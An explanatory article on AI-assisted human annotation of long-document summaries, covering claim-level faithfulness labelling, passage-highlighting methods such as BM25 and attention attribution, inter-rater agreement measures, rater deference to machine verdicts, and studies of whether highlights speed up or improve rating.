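# AI-assisted human annotation of long documents: highlighted passages, model verdicts and raters who defer to the machine

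## What does checking a long document involve, and where can AI help?

In AI-assisted annotation, software helps human raters, called annotators in many papers, label or score text. In the work described here, a rater goes through a summary or report one claim at a time (usually a sentence or clause) and decides whether a long source document supports each claim. Researchers use the labels to measure how often AI systems write things that their sources do not support. Raters increasingly get help from AI systems of the same kind.

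In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) had a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, summarise the hospital stays of 100 patients from their clinical notes. Software split one summary, about a 77-year-old man with an infection of the bile ducts, into 30 claims. One claim was "The patient was intubated due to worsening septic shock." But nurses had written in the notes that staff intubated him for a procedure and took the tube out shortly after he returned to intensive care. A rater checking this claim has to find those entries and then choose one of three labels. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), the final release of the data, defines the labels as follows: "supported" if the notes back the whole claim, "not supported" if they contradict it or back only part of it, and "not addressed" if they never mention it.

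Source documents in this field are commonly several thousand words long. The science-fiction stories in SQuALITY, a widely used collection, average 5,194 words, and their summaries average 227 (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023, *LongEval*). Other sources are longer, such as court judgments that average more than 14,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and entire books.

### Faithfulness and factual accuracy

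The rater judges whether the summary is faithful to its source, not whether it is true. Krishna and colleagues count a statement as an error if it contradicts the source, or if the source doesn't state, strongly imply or entail it. *VeriTrail* (2025) calls this the closed-domain setting, in which a model has source material and must stay faithful to it. In the open-domain setting, the model has no source and relies on what it learned in training.

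A summary can be faithful to its source without being true, and the reverse can also happen. Medical records contain misdiagnoses and outdated text that staff have copied forward, and a summary that repeats such a mistake is faithful but false. The doctors who wrote the patients' original discharge summaries knew things from bedside conversations and from notes that the dataset lacks, so many of their claims were presumably true but had no support in the available record.

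### Why length is the difficulty

With a fixed source, the rater knows where to look but may have a lot to read. One good passage is usually enough to mark a claim "supported", but unless the rater finds a contradiction, marking it "not supported" means searching the whole text and finding nothing. Raters told Krishna and colleagues that they searched well beyond the passages software had highlighted before they felt confident in marking a claim incorrect. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), which had raters check claims against web pages, builds the same asymmetry into its rules. If one rater finds evidence for or against a claim and another answers "not enough information", the first label is kept because it comes with a passage.

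Some claims can't be checked against a single passage. *FABLES* (2024), a study of book summaries, gives the example "X is the protagonist of the story", for which the evidence is the entire book. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) found that automatic checkers are also less reliable on dense claims whose meaning overlaps with large parts of the source.

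All this takes time. In the hospital study, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours giving three labels to each of 13,290 claims, or about two and a half minutes per label, even with keyword search of the records. For whole books, *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) cites $200 to $250 and ten hours of work per book, on top of reading time. Zhong and Litman (2025), in *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency*, call large-scale human assessment of lengthy texts impractical, and most of the papers Krishna and colleagues surveyed did not include it for long summaries.

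Raters often disagree on the hard answer, "not supported". On single-fact claims from the AI-written summaries, pairs of clinicians gave the same label 88.5% of the time. On claims that at least one clinician had called "not supported", they did so 34.0% of the time. Part of the drop comes from the selection, which leaves out every claim that all three clinicians called supported. When two raters outvote a third, only one pair in three matches. But the 34.0% figure also means that all three clinicians agreed on "not supported" for at most about a third of these claims, and probably for far fewer. Chung and colleagues note that clinicians may differ in how they search, how they interpret what they find and how strict they are.

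### Forms of assistance

Searching takes so much of the effort that it is the obvious task to give to software. Many tools do more than search, and they differ in how strongly they steer the rater towards an answer. The table lists the usual kinds of help from least to most steering, using the claim about intubation as an example.

| Form of assistance | What the rater sees | What remains for the rater |
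|---|---|---|
| Evidence highlights | The full notes, with the entries about the procedure marked | Read the marked entries, look for others, decide |
| Retrieved passages alone | A list of entries that the software picked out | Decide, and guess whether the list is complete |
| Explanation | A few sentences on how the entries bear on the claim | Check the reasoning against the entries |
| Verdict | "Not supported" | Agree or disagree |
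| Confidence score | "Not supported", with a figure such as 92% | Agree or disagree, and decide what the figure is worth |
| Labels already filled in | A form with "not supported" selected | Notice a mistake and change it |

The first two rows are evidence-only assistance, in which the rater sees passages or search results but no explanation, verdict or confidence score. The two differ more than they appear to, because a rater with a highlighted document can read beyond the highlights, while a rater with only a list cannot tell whether the software missed an entry or the entry never existed. The AI judge in *VeriFact* worked from such a list, and when the software supplied 50 entries instead of 5, many of its verdicts changed, more often than not to match the clinicians' consensus.

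The order is rough. An explanation usually reveals the verdict. The model's explanation for the intubation claim, that the notes showed intubation for procedures, leaves little doubt about the label. Tools also combine several forms on one screen, and a low confidence score might well prompt a second look that a verdict alone would not. The last row differs from the rest because a rater who does nothing has agreed, so disagreeing takes more effort.

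### Measuring agreement between raters

Researchers usually judge the quality of labels by inter-annotator agreement, how often independent raters give the same label. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of claims on which two raters match. It is easy to understand, but it overstates the quality of the labels. If nearly every claim is supported, two careless raters will match most of the time by chance.

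Cohen's kappa corrects for that luck. The formula is κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement to expect if each rater handed out labels at random, in the same proportions as before. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose that two raters label 100 claims:

| | Rater B: supported | Rater B: not supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
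| Rater A: supported | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Rater A: not supported | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The raters agree on 85 + 5 = 90 claims, so p_o is 0.90. Each says "supported" 90% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is then 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. If the claims had split evenly, with 45 in each matching cell and 5 in each of the others, percentage agreement would still be 90% but kappa would be 0.80. Fleiss' kappa works for more than two raters, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing labels and ordered scales.

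Real studies show the same gap. For *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026), two raters compared 269 sentences from AI news summaries with the source articles. They agreed on 87%, with a kappa of 0.67. For *From Articles to Premises* (2026), two raters judged whether extracted pieces of evidence made sense on their own. They also agreed 87% of the time, but their alpha was only 0.255 because both had called most of the items self-contained.

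All of these statistics assume that the raters worked separately. If two raters copy the same machine verdicts, they match on every claim and kappa is 1. The formula gives the same result for two raters who each read the source and reached the same conclusions.

### Deference, overreliance and two kinds of error

Deference means adopting the machine's verdict without an independent check. If the verdict is right, the rater's label is right too, but it adds nothing to the verdict. Overreliance is following the machine when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces these last two ideas to Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 called them misuse and disuse of automation.

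*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that how often a person agrees with an AI system does not show which of these has happened. Someone who accepts every suggestion from an accurate system will score well merely by complying. Counting mistakes on the items the machine got wrong is better, but still not enough, because people also make mistakes on their own. The sound measure of overreliance is how much less accurate assisted raters are than unassisted raters on items where the machine's verdict is wrong.

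Researchers studying automation in aviation and medicine divide the mistakes people make when using it into two kinds. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, quotes the standard definition from Mosier and colleagues. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, and a commission error is following a machine's wrong advice. In claim checking, a person makes an omission error by passing an unfaithful claim that the software left unflagged, and a commission error by rejecting a sound claim that it flagged by mistake.

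Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both kinds of error against an unassisted baseline. They asked 120 medical students to prescribe from lists that each contained one dangerous item. Without alerts, the students missed it in 49.1% of scenarios. Correct alerts cut that to 8.3%. When the system failed to flag the dangerous drug and flagged a safe one instead, students missed the danger in 77.8% of scenarios and withheld the safe drug in 64.3%, compared with 7.4% without alerts. They made these errors even though they had a drug reference and had been told that alerts were occasionally wrong. Because students missed about half of the dangerous prescriptions without alerts, overreliance accounts for only 28.7 percentage points of the 77.8%. The design is the right one to copy for claim checking, although prescribing is a different task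 and students are not experienced raters.

### Human labels as the yardstick

Deferring to a correct alert does no harm in a pharmacy, but deferring to a model does harm in evaluation, because researchers score models against human labels that they treat as correct, called gold labels. *VeriTrail* used human labels to compare automatic checkers on claims about books. GPT-4.1 Mini, given the full book, recognised 98.7% of the supported claims but only 17.7% of those that were not fully supported. If the raters had deferred to GPT-4.1 Mini, their labels would have hidden this weakness, since any model gets a perfect score against copies of its own verdicts.

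Researchers also use human labels to decide whether an automatic judge can stand in for people. *Peerify* (2026), a test of how well AI systems verify claims in peer reviews, reports that its automatic labels match a human consensus on 271 of 300 claims, with a kappa of 0.87. In the study of news summaries, the model's labels matched human ones on 94% of 880 sentences. These figures are only as reliable as the human labels behind them, and raters can disagree a good deal even without a machine's influence, as the clinicians did over "not supported".

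The comparisons with clinicians also need care. Chung and colleagues suggest that their system checks facts better than the average clinician, because it agreed with the gold labels 92.7% of the time while clinicians agreed with one another 88.5% of the time. But the first figure is for whole sentences and the second is for single-fact claims, on which the system's agreement was 88.8%. The system was also compared with a majority vote, while each clinician was compared with an individual colleague, whose labels are noisier.

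*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) relied on VeriScore, an automatic checker that splits a model's answer into claims and compares each with ten web search results. To audit VeriScore, two of the researchers labelled the same 300 claims. They saw each claim in context, with up to ten search results and, for biographies, passages from Wikipedia. They did not see VeriScore's verdicts, so they had evidence-only assistance and their labels were independent of the checker's.

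The two raters agreed with each other on 78% of the claims that both labelled (kappa 0.50). Where they agreed, their label matched VeriScore's on 84% of claims (kappa 0.65). They confirmed 97% of VeriScore's "supported" verdicts but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones, so its errors were mostly rejections of claims that the evidence supported. This is a small audit by people with a stake in the paper, and the 84% leaves out the claims on which the raters disagreed, which were probably the hardest. "Supported" also meant supported by web results. When Amatya and colleagues reran VeriScore on the biography claims with Wikipedia as the source, it found support for only two fifths of the claims it had accepted on web evidence.

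Even so, the gap between 97% and 65% is useful, and finding it depended on hiding the verdicts from the raters. If they had seen the verdicts and deferred to them, the 65% would have risen towards 100%, and the raters would have agreed with each other more. VeriScore would have looked better than it is, and the agreement figures would not have revealed the problem.

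## How does software find the passages to highlight?

Most highlighting tools follow the same steps. The software splits the text under evaluation into claims and the source document into sentences or paragraphs. It scores each passage for relevance to each claim, discards passages that score below a threshold, and highlights at most a fixed number of the rest on the rater's screen. The tools differ most in how they score passages, but every step affects what the rater sees.

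### From claim to highlight

Krishna and colleagues split summaries by cutting sentences at conjunctions and punctuation marks, which mostly produces clauses. This takes little computation, but a clause like "and later died there" contains no name or place to search for. *VeriTrail* used Claimify, a tool in which a language model rewrites a text as claims that make sense on their own. *VeriTrail* also broke compound claims into parts. For example, "Company X acquired two startups in 2020 as part of its expansion into healthcare" has one part about the purchases and another about the reason for them, and a source might support only one.

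Source passages vary in length. A single sentence is quick to read but often depends on its neighbours, so *LongDocFACTScore* (Bishop, Xie and Ananiadou, 2023) finds the most similar sentences and adds the sentences before and after each one. Some automatic checkers use far longer passages, such as AlignScore, with chunks of about 350 tokens, and one version of MiniCheck, with chunks of about 32,000, which would be useless as highlights.

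Comparing every summary sentence with every source sentence produces many pairs to score. The biomedical articles that Bishop and colleagues used average 124 sentences and their summaries nine, which makes 1,116 pairs per summary. Slow scoring methods therefore need a faster method to shortlist source sentences first. On 15 samples, Bishop and colleagues needed 134 seconds to score every source sentence with a language model, but 8 seconds when a quick similarity search first picked three candidates for each summary sentence.

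Krishna and colleagues showed at most five highlights per claim, which keeps the screen readable. They also discarded matches that scored below 0.3, so the software can show nothing when no passage resembles the claim. Without a threshold, a tool that always returns its five best matches will highlight something for every claim, including invented ones.

### Word overlap

The oldest scoring methods count shared words. The best known is BM25, a ranking formula from search engines, which Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, derive from a statistical model of relevance. It is still in use. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, used it to fetch three extracts from web pages for each sentence that GPT-5 had to check. A common version scores a passage D against a claim Q as follows:

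score(D, Q) = Σ IDF(q) × f(q, D) × (k₁ + 1) / [f(q, D) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |D| / avgdl)]

The sum runs over the words q of the claim. f(q, D) is the number of times q occurs in the passage, |D| is the passage's length in words and avgdl is the average length of all passages. IDF, the inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight:

IDF(q) = ln[1 + (N − n(q) + 0.5) / (n(q) + 0.5)]

N is the number of passages, and n(q) is the number that contain q. The constant k₁ is usually about 1.2 to 2.0, and b is usually about 0.75. With k₁ at 1.2 and b at 0.75, a word that occurs twice in a passage of average length adds 1.375 times as much to the score as a word that occurs once, and further repetition can't raise that multiple above 2.2. In a passage twice the average length, a single match adds 71% as much as it would in one of average length.

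For example, the software might match the claim that the hospital patient "was intubated due to worsening septic shock" against notes made up of four invented entries, each six words long. Removing the most common words from the claim leaves "patient", "intubated", "worsening", "septic" and "shock". Because the entries are the same length and no word repeats within an entry, each matching word adds its inverse document frequency (IDF) to the entry's score, which is 1.20 for a word found in one entry and 0.69 for a word found in two.

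| Entry | Matching words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Septic shock worsening, pressors increased overnight | septic, shock, worsening | 2.59 |
| Septic shock resolving, patient more alert | septic, shock, patient | 2.08 |
| Patient intubated for bile duct procedure | patient, intubated | 1.90 |
| Breathing tube removed after the procedure | none | 0 |

The claim is wrong because staff intubated the patient for a procedure. The entry that shows this ranks third, and the entry about removing the tube scores zero because it shares no words with the claim. If the software could highlight at most two entries, the rater would see only the ones about septic shock, and the first of those appears to support the claim.

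### Embeddings, entailment and trained alignment

Embedding models can match different words with similar meanings. A good model would connect "intubated" with "breathing tube". These models turn each sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers, and sentences with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v, u·v / (|u| × |v|). It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. But two sentences can be close in meaning and still disagree on the detail that matters, such as the reason for an intubation.

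Entailment models address that problem directly. They estimate the probability that a passage implies a claim, contradicts it or does neither, so in principle they can find contradicting passages as readily as supporting ones. INFUSE, one of the methods that *VeriTrail* was compared with, ranks source sentences by entailment in either direction. It adds the top-ranked sentences to a set of evidence until the estimated probability that the set neither implies nor contradicts the claim starts to rise. On claims drawn from a collection of 1,479 news articles, INFUSE accepted only 0.3% of those that people had labeled fully supported. The test measured its verdicts, so a poor choice of sentences may be only part of the reason.

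Trained alignment models learn from examples that link summary sentences to their sources. One is SuperPAL, which Krishna and colleagues used for their highlights. *GenAudit*, by a different team (Krishna, Ramprasad and colleagues, 2024), trained language models on Wikipedia summaries in which people had linked each sentence to a minimal set of article sentences that together supported it. The model reads the whole document with its sentences numbered and returns the numbers of the evidence sentences, so one step replaces the scoring, the threshold and the cap. *VeriTrail* gets similar output by prompting a general-purpose model. It discards any number that matches no real sentence, which rules out invented quotations.

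### Attribution from a model's attention

Another approach uses the internal workings of a language model. As a model processes text, its attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution*, run the source document and the generated text through a model and read off the weights between them. A model has many sets of weights, called heads, in each of its layers. The method takes one layer near the middle and averages over its H heads:

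S(i, j) = (1/H) × Σ A_h(i, j)

A_h(i, j) is the weight that head h gives to source token j when the model predicts token i of the generated text. For each generated token, the software keeps the two source tokens with the highest averages. When someone selects a phrase, the software pools the source tokens for all the words in the phrase. It then removes any that are two or more tokens away from the others, because models often put a lot of attention on meaningless tokens such as punctuation marks.

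Another problem is that most language models work from left to right. In "The company earned one million dollars in 2012", the model has not yet reached "million dollars" or "2012" when it gets to "one". Ding and colleagues therefore use a grammar parser to find the nearest verb, "earned", and the words that belong to it, and add up the source tokens for all of them. This raised Qwen2 7B's accuracy from 79.4% to 93.3% on a test of finding the right passage. On a test of finding the right sentence, accuracy rose from 70.9% to 84.6%, where GPT-4 scored 62.1%.

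The makers of commercial models do not usually reveal attention weights, so the software runs the finished text through a small open model instead. This also lets it work on text by human writers. However, both tests concentrate on phrases that were copied word for word from the source and selected by models, so they provide little evidence about summaries that rephrase heavily. Because the method picks two source tokens for each generated token whether or not the source supports it, an invented sentence will usually get highlights too.

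### Recall and missed passages

Recall at k is the share of claims for which the right passage is among the k highest-scoring ones. Krishna and colleagues compared eight methods on claims from human-written summaries, for which they had marked the best supporting sentences by hand. The best method, SuperPAL, had a recall at 5 of 0.68. With a cap of five highlights, then, about a third of claims would lack their key sentence, even before the threshold removed anything. Recall at k does not apply to claims with no relevant passage.

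If the software misses a passage that supports the claim, the rater either spends time finding it or wrongly marks the claim "not supported". If the missed passage contradicts the claim, the rater gets no warning, and a similar-looking highlight may be enough for the rater to accept the claim. That would be an omission error caused by the search, even with no verdict on the screen.

Highlights can have high recall and still give incomplete evidence. Raters who reviewed GenAudit's highlights on news articles, medical conversations and Reddit posts put its recall at 91%, counted over individual evidence sentences, and its precision (the share of highlighted sentences that were relevant) at 95%. Yet the highlights were enough to judge only 86% of summary sentences, since some need more than one passage. The 91% may also be too high, because the raters saw the highlights first and added missing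 evidence only if they found the highlights insufficient. A passage that nobody thought to look for did not count as a miss. On Wikipedia articles that people had already linked to their summaries, the same model's recall was 81%, though the difference in documents may explain part of the gap.

### What raters saw in four projects

GenAudit shows the source document on the left and the generated text on the right. Pointing at a marker beside a generated sentence highlights the matching source sentence, and clicking the marker scrolls the document there. It also colours unsupported words red and suggests replacements, which amounts to a verdict. In a trial, four raters had three minutes per summary to find errors that Krishna, Ramprasad and colleagues had inserted using GPT-3.5 Turbo. The raters found 79.4% of the wrong words with GenAudit and 62.2% without it. Because they saw highlights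 and suggested corrections together, it is unclear how much each contributed.

For the Gray Zone dataset, two graduate students labelled 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries. Ding and colleagues had noticed that finding the evidence was the slowest part of the work, so they built their attention method into a web-based tool. When a rater selected a summary sentence, the tool highlighted the related text in the document. If the document did not support the sentence directly, the rater searched the web to see whether outside knowledge did.

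The raters had evidence-only assistance for just the first round of labels. Five language models then judged most of the sentences, and the raters reviewed every sentence where any model disagreed with the human label. They would not have reviewed a mistake they shared with all five models. One of the five, GPT-5, later outperformed every other system on the finished dataset except a version of itself with web extracts. The review may have helped GPT-5, but nobody has measured by how much.

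For LongSciVerify, a dataset of summaries of biomedical and physics articles, Bishop and colleagues had six volunteers with scientific or medical training judge three sentences from each summary. Next to each sentence, the volunteers saw two snippets from the article, each one to three sentences long, which the software had chosen by embedding similarity. Together the snippets contained at most six sentences, which is about 5% of an average biomedical article in the set and about 2.4% of an average physics article. The software applied no similarity threshold, so every summary sentence came with two snippets.

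The four freelancers who rated claims for *VeriTrail* had no highlights, but they had less text to search. The AI-written answers they checked drew on a collection of 1,479 news articles, and the freelancers received only the 9 or 10 articles about the news story behind each question. They worked with a Word file of the articles and a spreadsheet of claims, searched with Ctrl+F and pasted in quotations to justify their labels. One of the researchers labelled the same claims with access to the whole collection. The researcher's label was final for the 13% of claims that could not be decided from the 9 or 10 articles.

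### Where matching fails

Software has no passage to highlight when a fact is missing from the document, and missing facts are common. In the Gray Zone dataset, 12% of sentences contained fabrications and another 9% needed outside knowledge. One summary stated that the golfer Jack Nicklaus had won the Masters Tournament six times, while the article mentioned only his green jackets. Software can highlight the mention of the jackets, but the article doesn't say that a green jacket means a Masters title. A rater who worked for Krishna and colleagues recalled cases in which the story never mentioned the claim and almost none of the highlights made sense.

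Pronouns make relevant passages harder to find because they replace words that the software could match. *VeriTrail* gives the example of the claim "John Smith was the CEO of Company X" and the source sentence "He served as its CEO from 2006-2010." The only distinctive word they share is "CEO". Even if the software finds the sentence, someone who reads it in isolation can't tell who "he" is. Raters told Krishna and colleagues that highlights sometimes left out a character's name or mixed up similar things from different parts of the text.

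Numbers are difficult to match because a document may contain many similar ones. A LongSciVerify summary stated that a gene was found in 98% of bacterial samples from urinary infections. The two snippets gave figures of 97%, 98% and 100%, all from earlier studies that the article cited. The rater marked the summary sentence as supported, although it reads like the article's own finding and the snippets do not show what the article found.

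A claim may also depend on several passages, none of which is convincing alone. For the claim about Company X, one document might mention the first purchase, another the second and a third the move into healthcare. Each passage matches only part of the claim, so each may score below a less useful passage that repeats more of the claim's words. The software must also find all the passages. If it finds each one 68% of the time, and the chances are independent, it finds both of two passages only 46% of the time.

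A false claim makes a misleading query because the software searches for similar text, which is usually the true statement the claim distorts or another passage on the same subject. In LongSciVerify, the search returned the same two snippets for two sentences from one summary, but a rater marked one sentence as supported and the other as unsupported. The search had found the right subject both times, but its results did not indicate that one of the sentences was wrong. This is one reason not to treat a relevance score as a measure of support.

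### Highlights in the full text or extracts alone

Without the full document, LongSciVerify raters could judge only whether two snippets support a sentence, which is not always the same as whether the article does. In *VeriTrail*, raters had 9 or 10 complete articles, yet 13% of claims needed further articles. This gives some idea of how often a restricted source can leave out needed evidence, and the share could well be larger with only two snippets.

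Raters agree more easily when they work from extracts, since they all look at the same few sentences. When Bishop and colleagues averaged the labels for each summary, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.82 for biomedical articles and 0.70 for physics articles. They reported an alpha of 0.61 for the biomedical summaries of Krishna and colleagues, whose raters had whole articles. This is only a rough comparison, because the summaries and raters were different. But if a search misses the decisive passage, everyone who relies on it is likely to make the same mistake, which won't lower their agreement.

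The choice of extracts can also favour the system under test. Bishop and colleagues used LongSciVerify to evaluate their own automatic metric, which finds the three most similar snippets for each summary sentence by embedding similarity and scores the sentence against them. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how well the metric's ranking of summaries matched the human ranking. On the biomedical half of LongSciVerify, adding the snippet search raised tau from 0.39 to 0.61. Against the labels from raters who had whole articles, it raised tau only from 0.22 to 0.29. The two tests used summaries from different systems, with 40 to 45 summaries in each, so chance and other differences could explain some of the gap. But the LongSciVerify raters and the metric had relied on the same kind of search, so both the human labels and the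 metric's scores left out whatever it missed.

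## Do highlights make raters faster, more accurate or more consistent?

In an early test on short news articles, highlights made raters faster and increased their agreement. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, trained a checker called FactCC. One version highlighted the part of the article that should support a claim and the part of the claim that looked wrong. In one example, a summary said a publicist was at home with "his grandchildren", but the publicist had been talking about the blues musician B.B. King.

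Crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk judged 100 claims, half of them faithful, with three workers per claim. With highlights, the average time fell from 225 seconds to 178 (21%), and Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.16 to 0.25. The paper reports this rise as 38%, but it is 61% relative to the starting figure. A kappa of 0.25 is still poor agreement, and the researchers had already given up on a larger crowdsourced dataset because workers agreed too little.

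Workers rated the article highlights at least somewhat helpful in about 92% of responses, and the claim highlights in 81%. The instructions described both as suggestions, but Kryściński and colleagues recognised that the highlights might have biased the workers. They therefore repeated the task without highlights and asked workers to mark the relevant words themselves. The workers' selection contained the software's entire selection in about 65% of cases. Among workers who gave the correct label, that figure was 75% for articles and 81% for claims.

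So the software often chose words that people would have chosen anyway. But measuring bias requires checking whether workers with highlights made more labeling mistakes than workers without them where the highlights were misleading. The paper gives no accuracy figures for either group, so the extra agreement could have come from better reading or from following the same marks. Following the marks would be a serious problem because marking part of a claim as wrong amounts to a verdict, and this version of FactCC scored only 73% on a test where guessing would score 50%.

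### Judging clauses instead of whole summaries

Krishna and colleagues studied much longer documents. They first surveyed 162 papers from 2018 to 2022 that used datasets with summaries averaging at least 150 words. Of these, 101 had no human evaluation and 17 used it only for short summaries. In the other 44, raters scored or compared whole summaries in 37 papers and judged smaller units in only six. Twelve papers reported agreement between raters, and two released their raw labels.

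The team compared the two approaches on 120 summaries of science-fiction stories and biomedical articles. Three raters gave each summary an overall score, and three others marked each clause as supported or not. A summary's clause-level score was the share of clauses that a rater marked as supported. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between raters' scores was lower with clause-level scoring, falling from 18.5 to 6.8 for stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 for biomedical articles. In a third set, in which the models could not copy long phrases from the biomedical articles, it fell from 11.7 to 9.3. Both methods ranked the summarisation systems in the same order.

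Some of this improvement comes from averaging many yes-or-no answers, which partly cancels out individual mistakes. The clause-level raters also had highlights, which the instructions for the overall scores don't mention. Still, the individual clause labels were fairly consistent. All three raters agreed on 82% of clauses from the story summaries and 74% from the biomedical ones.

Clause-level judging takes more work, so Krishna and colleagues also calculated what would happen if each rater judged a random half of the clauses. The resulting ranking of summaries was close to the ranking from all clauses (Kendall's tau between 0.78 and 0.89), but the standard deviation between raters was 30% to 40% higher.

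### The highlight experiment

Krishna and colleagues chose SuperPAL for their experiment because it had the best recall of eight methods. The table shows each method's recall at 3, 5 and 10, measured on 125 clauses from human-written story summaries.

| Method | How it matches | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperPAL | Trained alignment | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| MultiVers | Trained fact-checking model | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
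| BM25 | Shared words, weighted by rarity | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| SIM | Sentence embeddings | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| ROUGE-1 | Shared words | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| BERTScore | Word embeddings | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| DPR | Embeddings trained for search | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| SummaC | Entailment | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.34 |

BM25, which dates from the 1990s, beat five of the other seven methods in the top-three comparison.

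For the main experiment, the researchers altered 50 clauses from human-written story summaries by swapping names or adding negations. They adjusted the rest of each summary so that it didn't contradict the altered clause. Raters then judged these clauses and 50 unaltered ones under three conditions: with no highlights, with SuperPAL's highlights, or with highlights the researchers had chosen by hand. No rater saw the same summary under more than one condition.

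| Measure | No highlights | SuperPAL's highlights | Highlights chosen by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93% | 92% | 92% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Median seconds per clause, all clauses | 41.4 | 48.2 | 40.4 |
| Median seconds per clause, first five clauses | 115.6 | 84.6 | 60.4 |

Highlights saved time only at the start of a summary. SuperPAL's highlights cut the median time for the first five clauses by 27%, and the hand-picked highlights by 48%. But over all the clauses, raters with SuperPAL's highlights were 16% slower than raters with none, and the hand-picked highlights made almost no difference.

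Accuracy and agreement did not improve either, although the small differences between conditions may be due to chance. Accuracy differed by one percentage point, or one clause in 100, and the margin of error on 93% is about five points either way. Agreement, measured by kappa, fell from 0.71 to 0.64, which is equivalent to about three or four fewer matches per 100 pairs of labels.

The experiment could also have missed a benefit, because raters who already scored 93% had little room to improve. But the altered clauses should have suited highlights well. If a summary swaps one character's name for another, the story usually contains the true version in similar words. None of the clauses was completely invented, with nothing in the story to highlight.

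### Do raters learn the document?

Krishna and colleagues attribute these results to learning. After judging several clauses, raters know the story and no longer need help finding things in it. The timing records are consistent with this explanation, since raters sped up considerably after the first fifth of a summary, with or without highlights.

The raters' comments are also consistent with this. Of the five who answered a questionnaire about their earlier work on AI-written summaries, four found the highlights useful only sometimes. Three said they could not have relied on highlights alone, and the other two said they could have done so only sometimes, for stories. One had tried skimming but found it easier to read the whole document first. If raters in the experiment also read the whole document first, they spent much of the time recorded for the first clauses reading. Highlights may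 have reduced that reading time or only postponed it.

Learning explains why the benefit fades, but not why SuperPAL's highlights made raters slower overall. These raters were faster on the first clauses, so they must have lost time on later ones. Poor matches are a likely cause, because the hand-picked highlights did not slow raters down. One rater commented that for inaccurate summaries "the hints were often a mess", and another called keyword search "usually a safer bet than using the hints".

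A direct test would give raters a new document for every claim, so that they couldn't learn the document. *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (Ramírez, Baez and colleagues, 2019) came close to this with a different task, in which crowd workers read research abstracts and decided whether each study involved technology for online social interaction. When 83% of the abstracts had useful highlights, the median decision time fell from 23.4 seconds to 13.1 with six abstracts per page, and from 31.5 seconds to 20.7 in longer sessions with three per page. Median accuracy was 67% with and without highlights.

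These savings of 44% and 34% support the learning explanation, since each abstract was new to the worker. But they come from short texts. The groups may also have differed, because with six abstracts per page, 41% of workers offered the highlighted version accepted it, compared with 23% for the plain version.

Ramírez and colleagues also found that workers made fewer mistakes as they gained experience, but only if they had highlights. So although highlights become less useful as workers get to know a document, they may become more useful as workers practice with them.

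### Why the two studies differ

The FactCC workers read news articles from a collection that averages about 800 words per article, while the stories in the later study averaged more than 5,000. Highlights can save raters more searching in a longer text, so length alone should have made them more useful in the later study. But a longer text also contains more passages that resemble the claim without confirming or refuting it, and more context that a highlighted sentence leaves out.

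The number of claims per document probably matters more. FactCC workers judged one sentence per item, so they had to familiarize themselves with an article to produce a single label. Raters of a whole story summary could use the same familiarity to judge many clauses.

Copying may also have helped FactCC, because the news summarisers of the time mostly reworded single sentences, which software can easily match to the source. Krishna and colleagues' raters likewise found highlights most useful for near-verbatim text. But copying can't be the whole explanation, because raters found highlights less useful for the human-written biomedical summaries than for the stories, even though 54% of two-word sequences in the biomedical summaries came from the source, compared with 16% for stories. The search often made mistakes with numbers, acronyms and references to other papers.

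The quality of the search may be another reason. FactCC had been trained on about a million examples made from the same collection of news articles, whereas SuperPAL was simply the best method available for stories. No common test compares the two, but the hand-picked highlights show how much a better search could have helped. They saved time only on the early clauses and did not improve accuracy.

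The raters also differed. Krishna and colleagues tried Mechanical Turk workers on a similar task and got 62% accuracy and a kappa of 0.15, almost the same kappa as FactCC's unassisted workers. They then hired freelancers who had scored at least 85% on a qualifying test. Highlights can raise agreement more among weak raters, who agree less to begin with, whether by helping them read or by giving them the same answer to copy.

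Highlights may also make weak raters more accurate. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of crowd workers passed the attention checks, and many marked too many errors. The researchers suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a fact in a long source marked it as wrong. A highlight on the right sentence might prevent that mistake, which careful freelancers would rarely make.

Pay can also affect timing. Ramírez and colleagues paid five cents per abstract, which gave workers a reason to use the highlights to save time, whereas the freelancers earned an hourly wage. *Attributable by Construction* (2026), which timed raters as they checked 765 items, paid them by the hour for this reason.

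### What the 2023 results can say about newer tools

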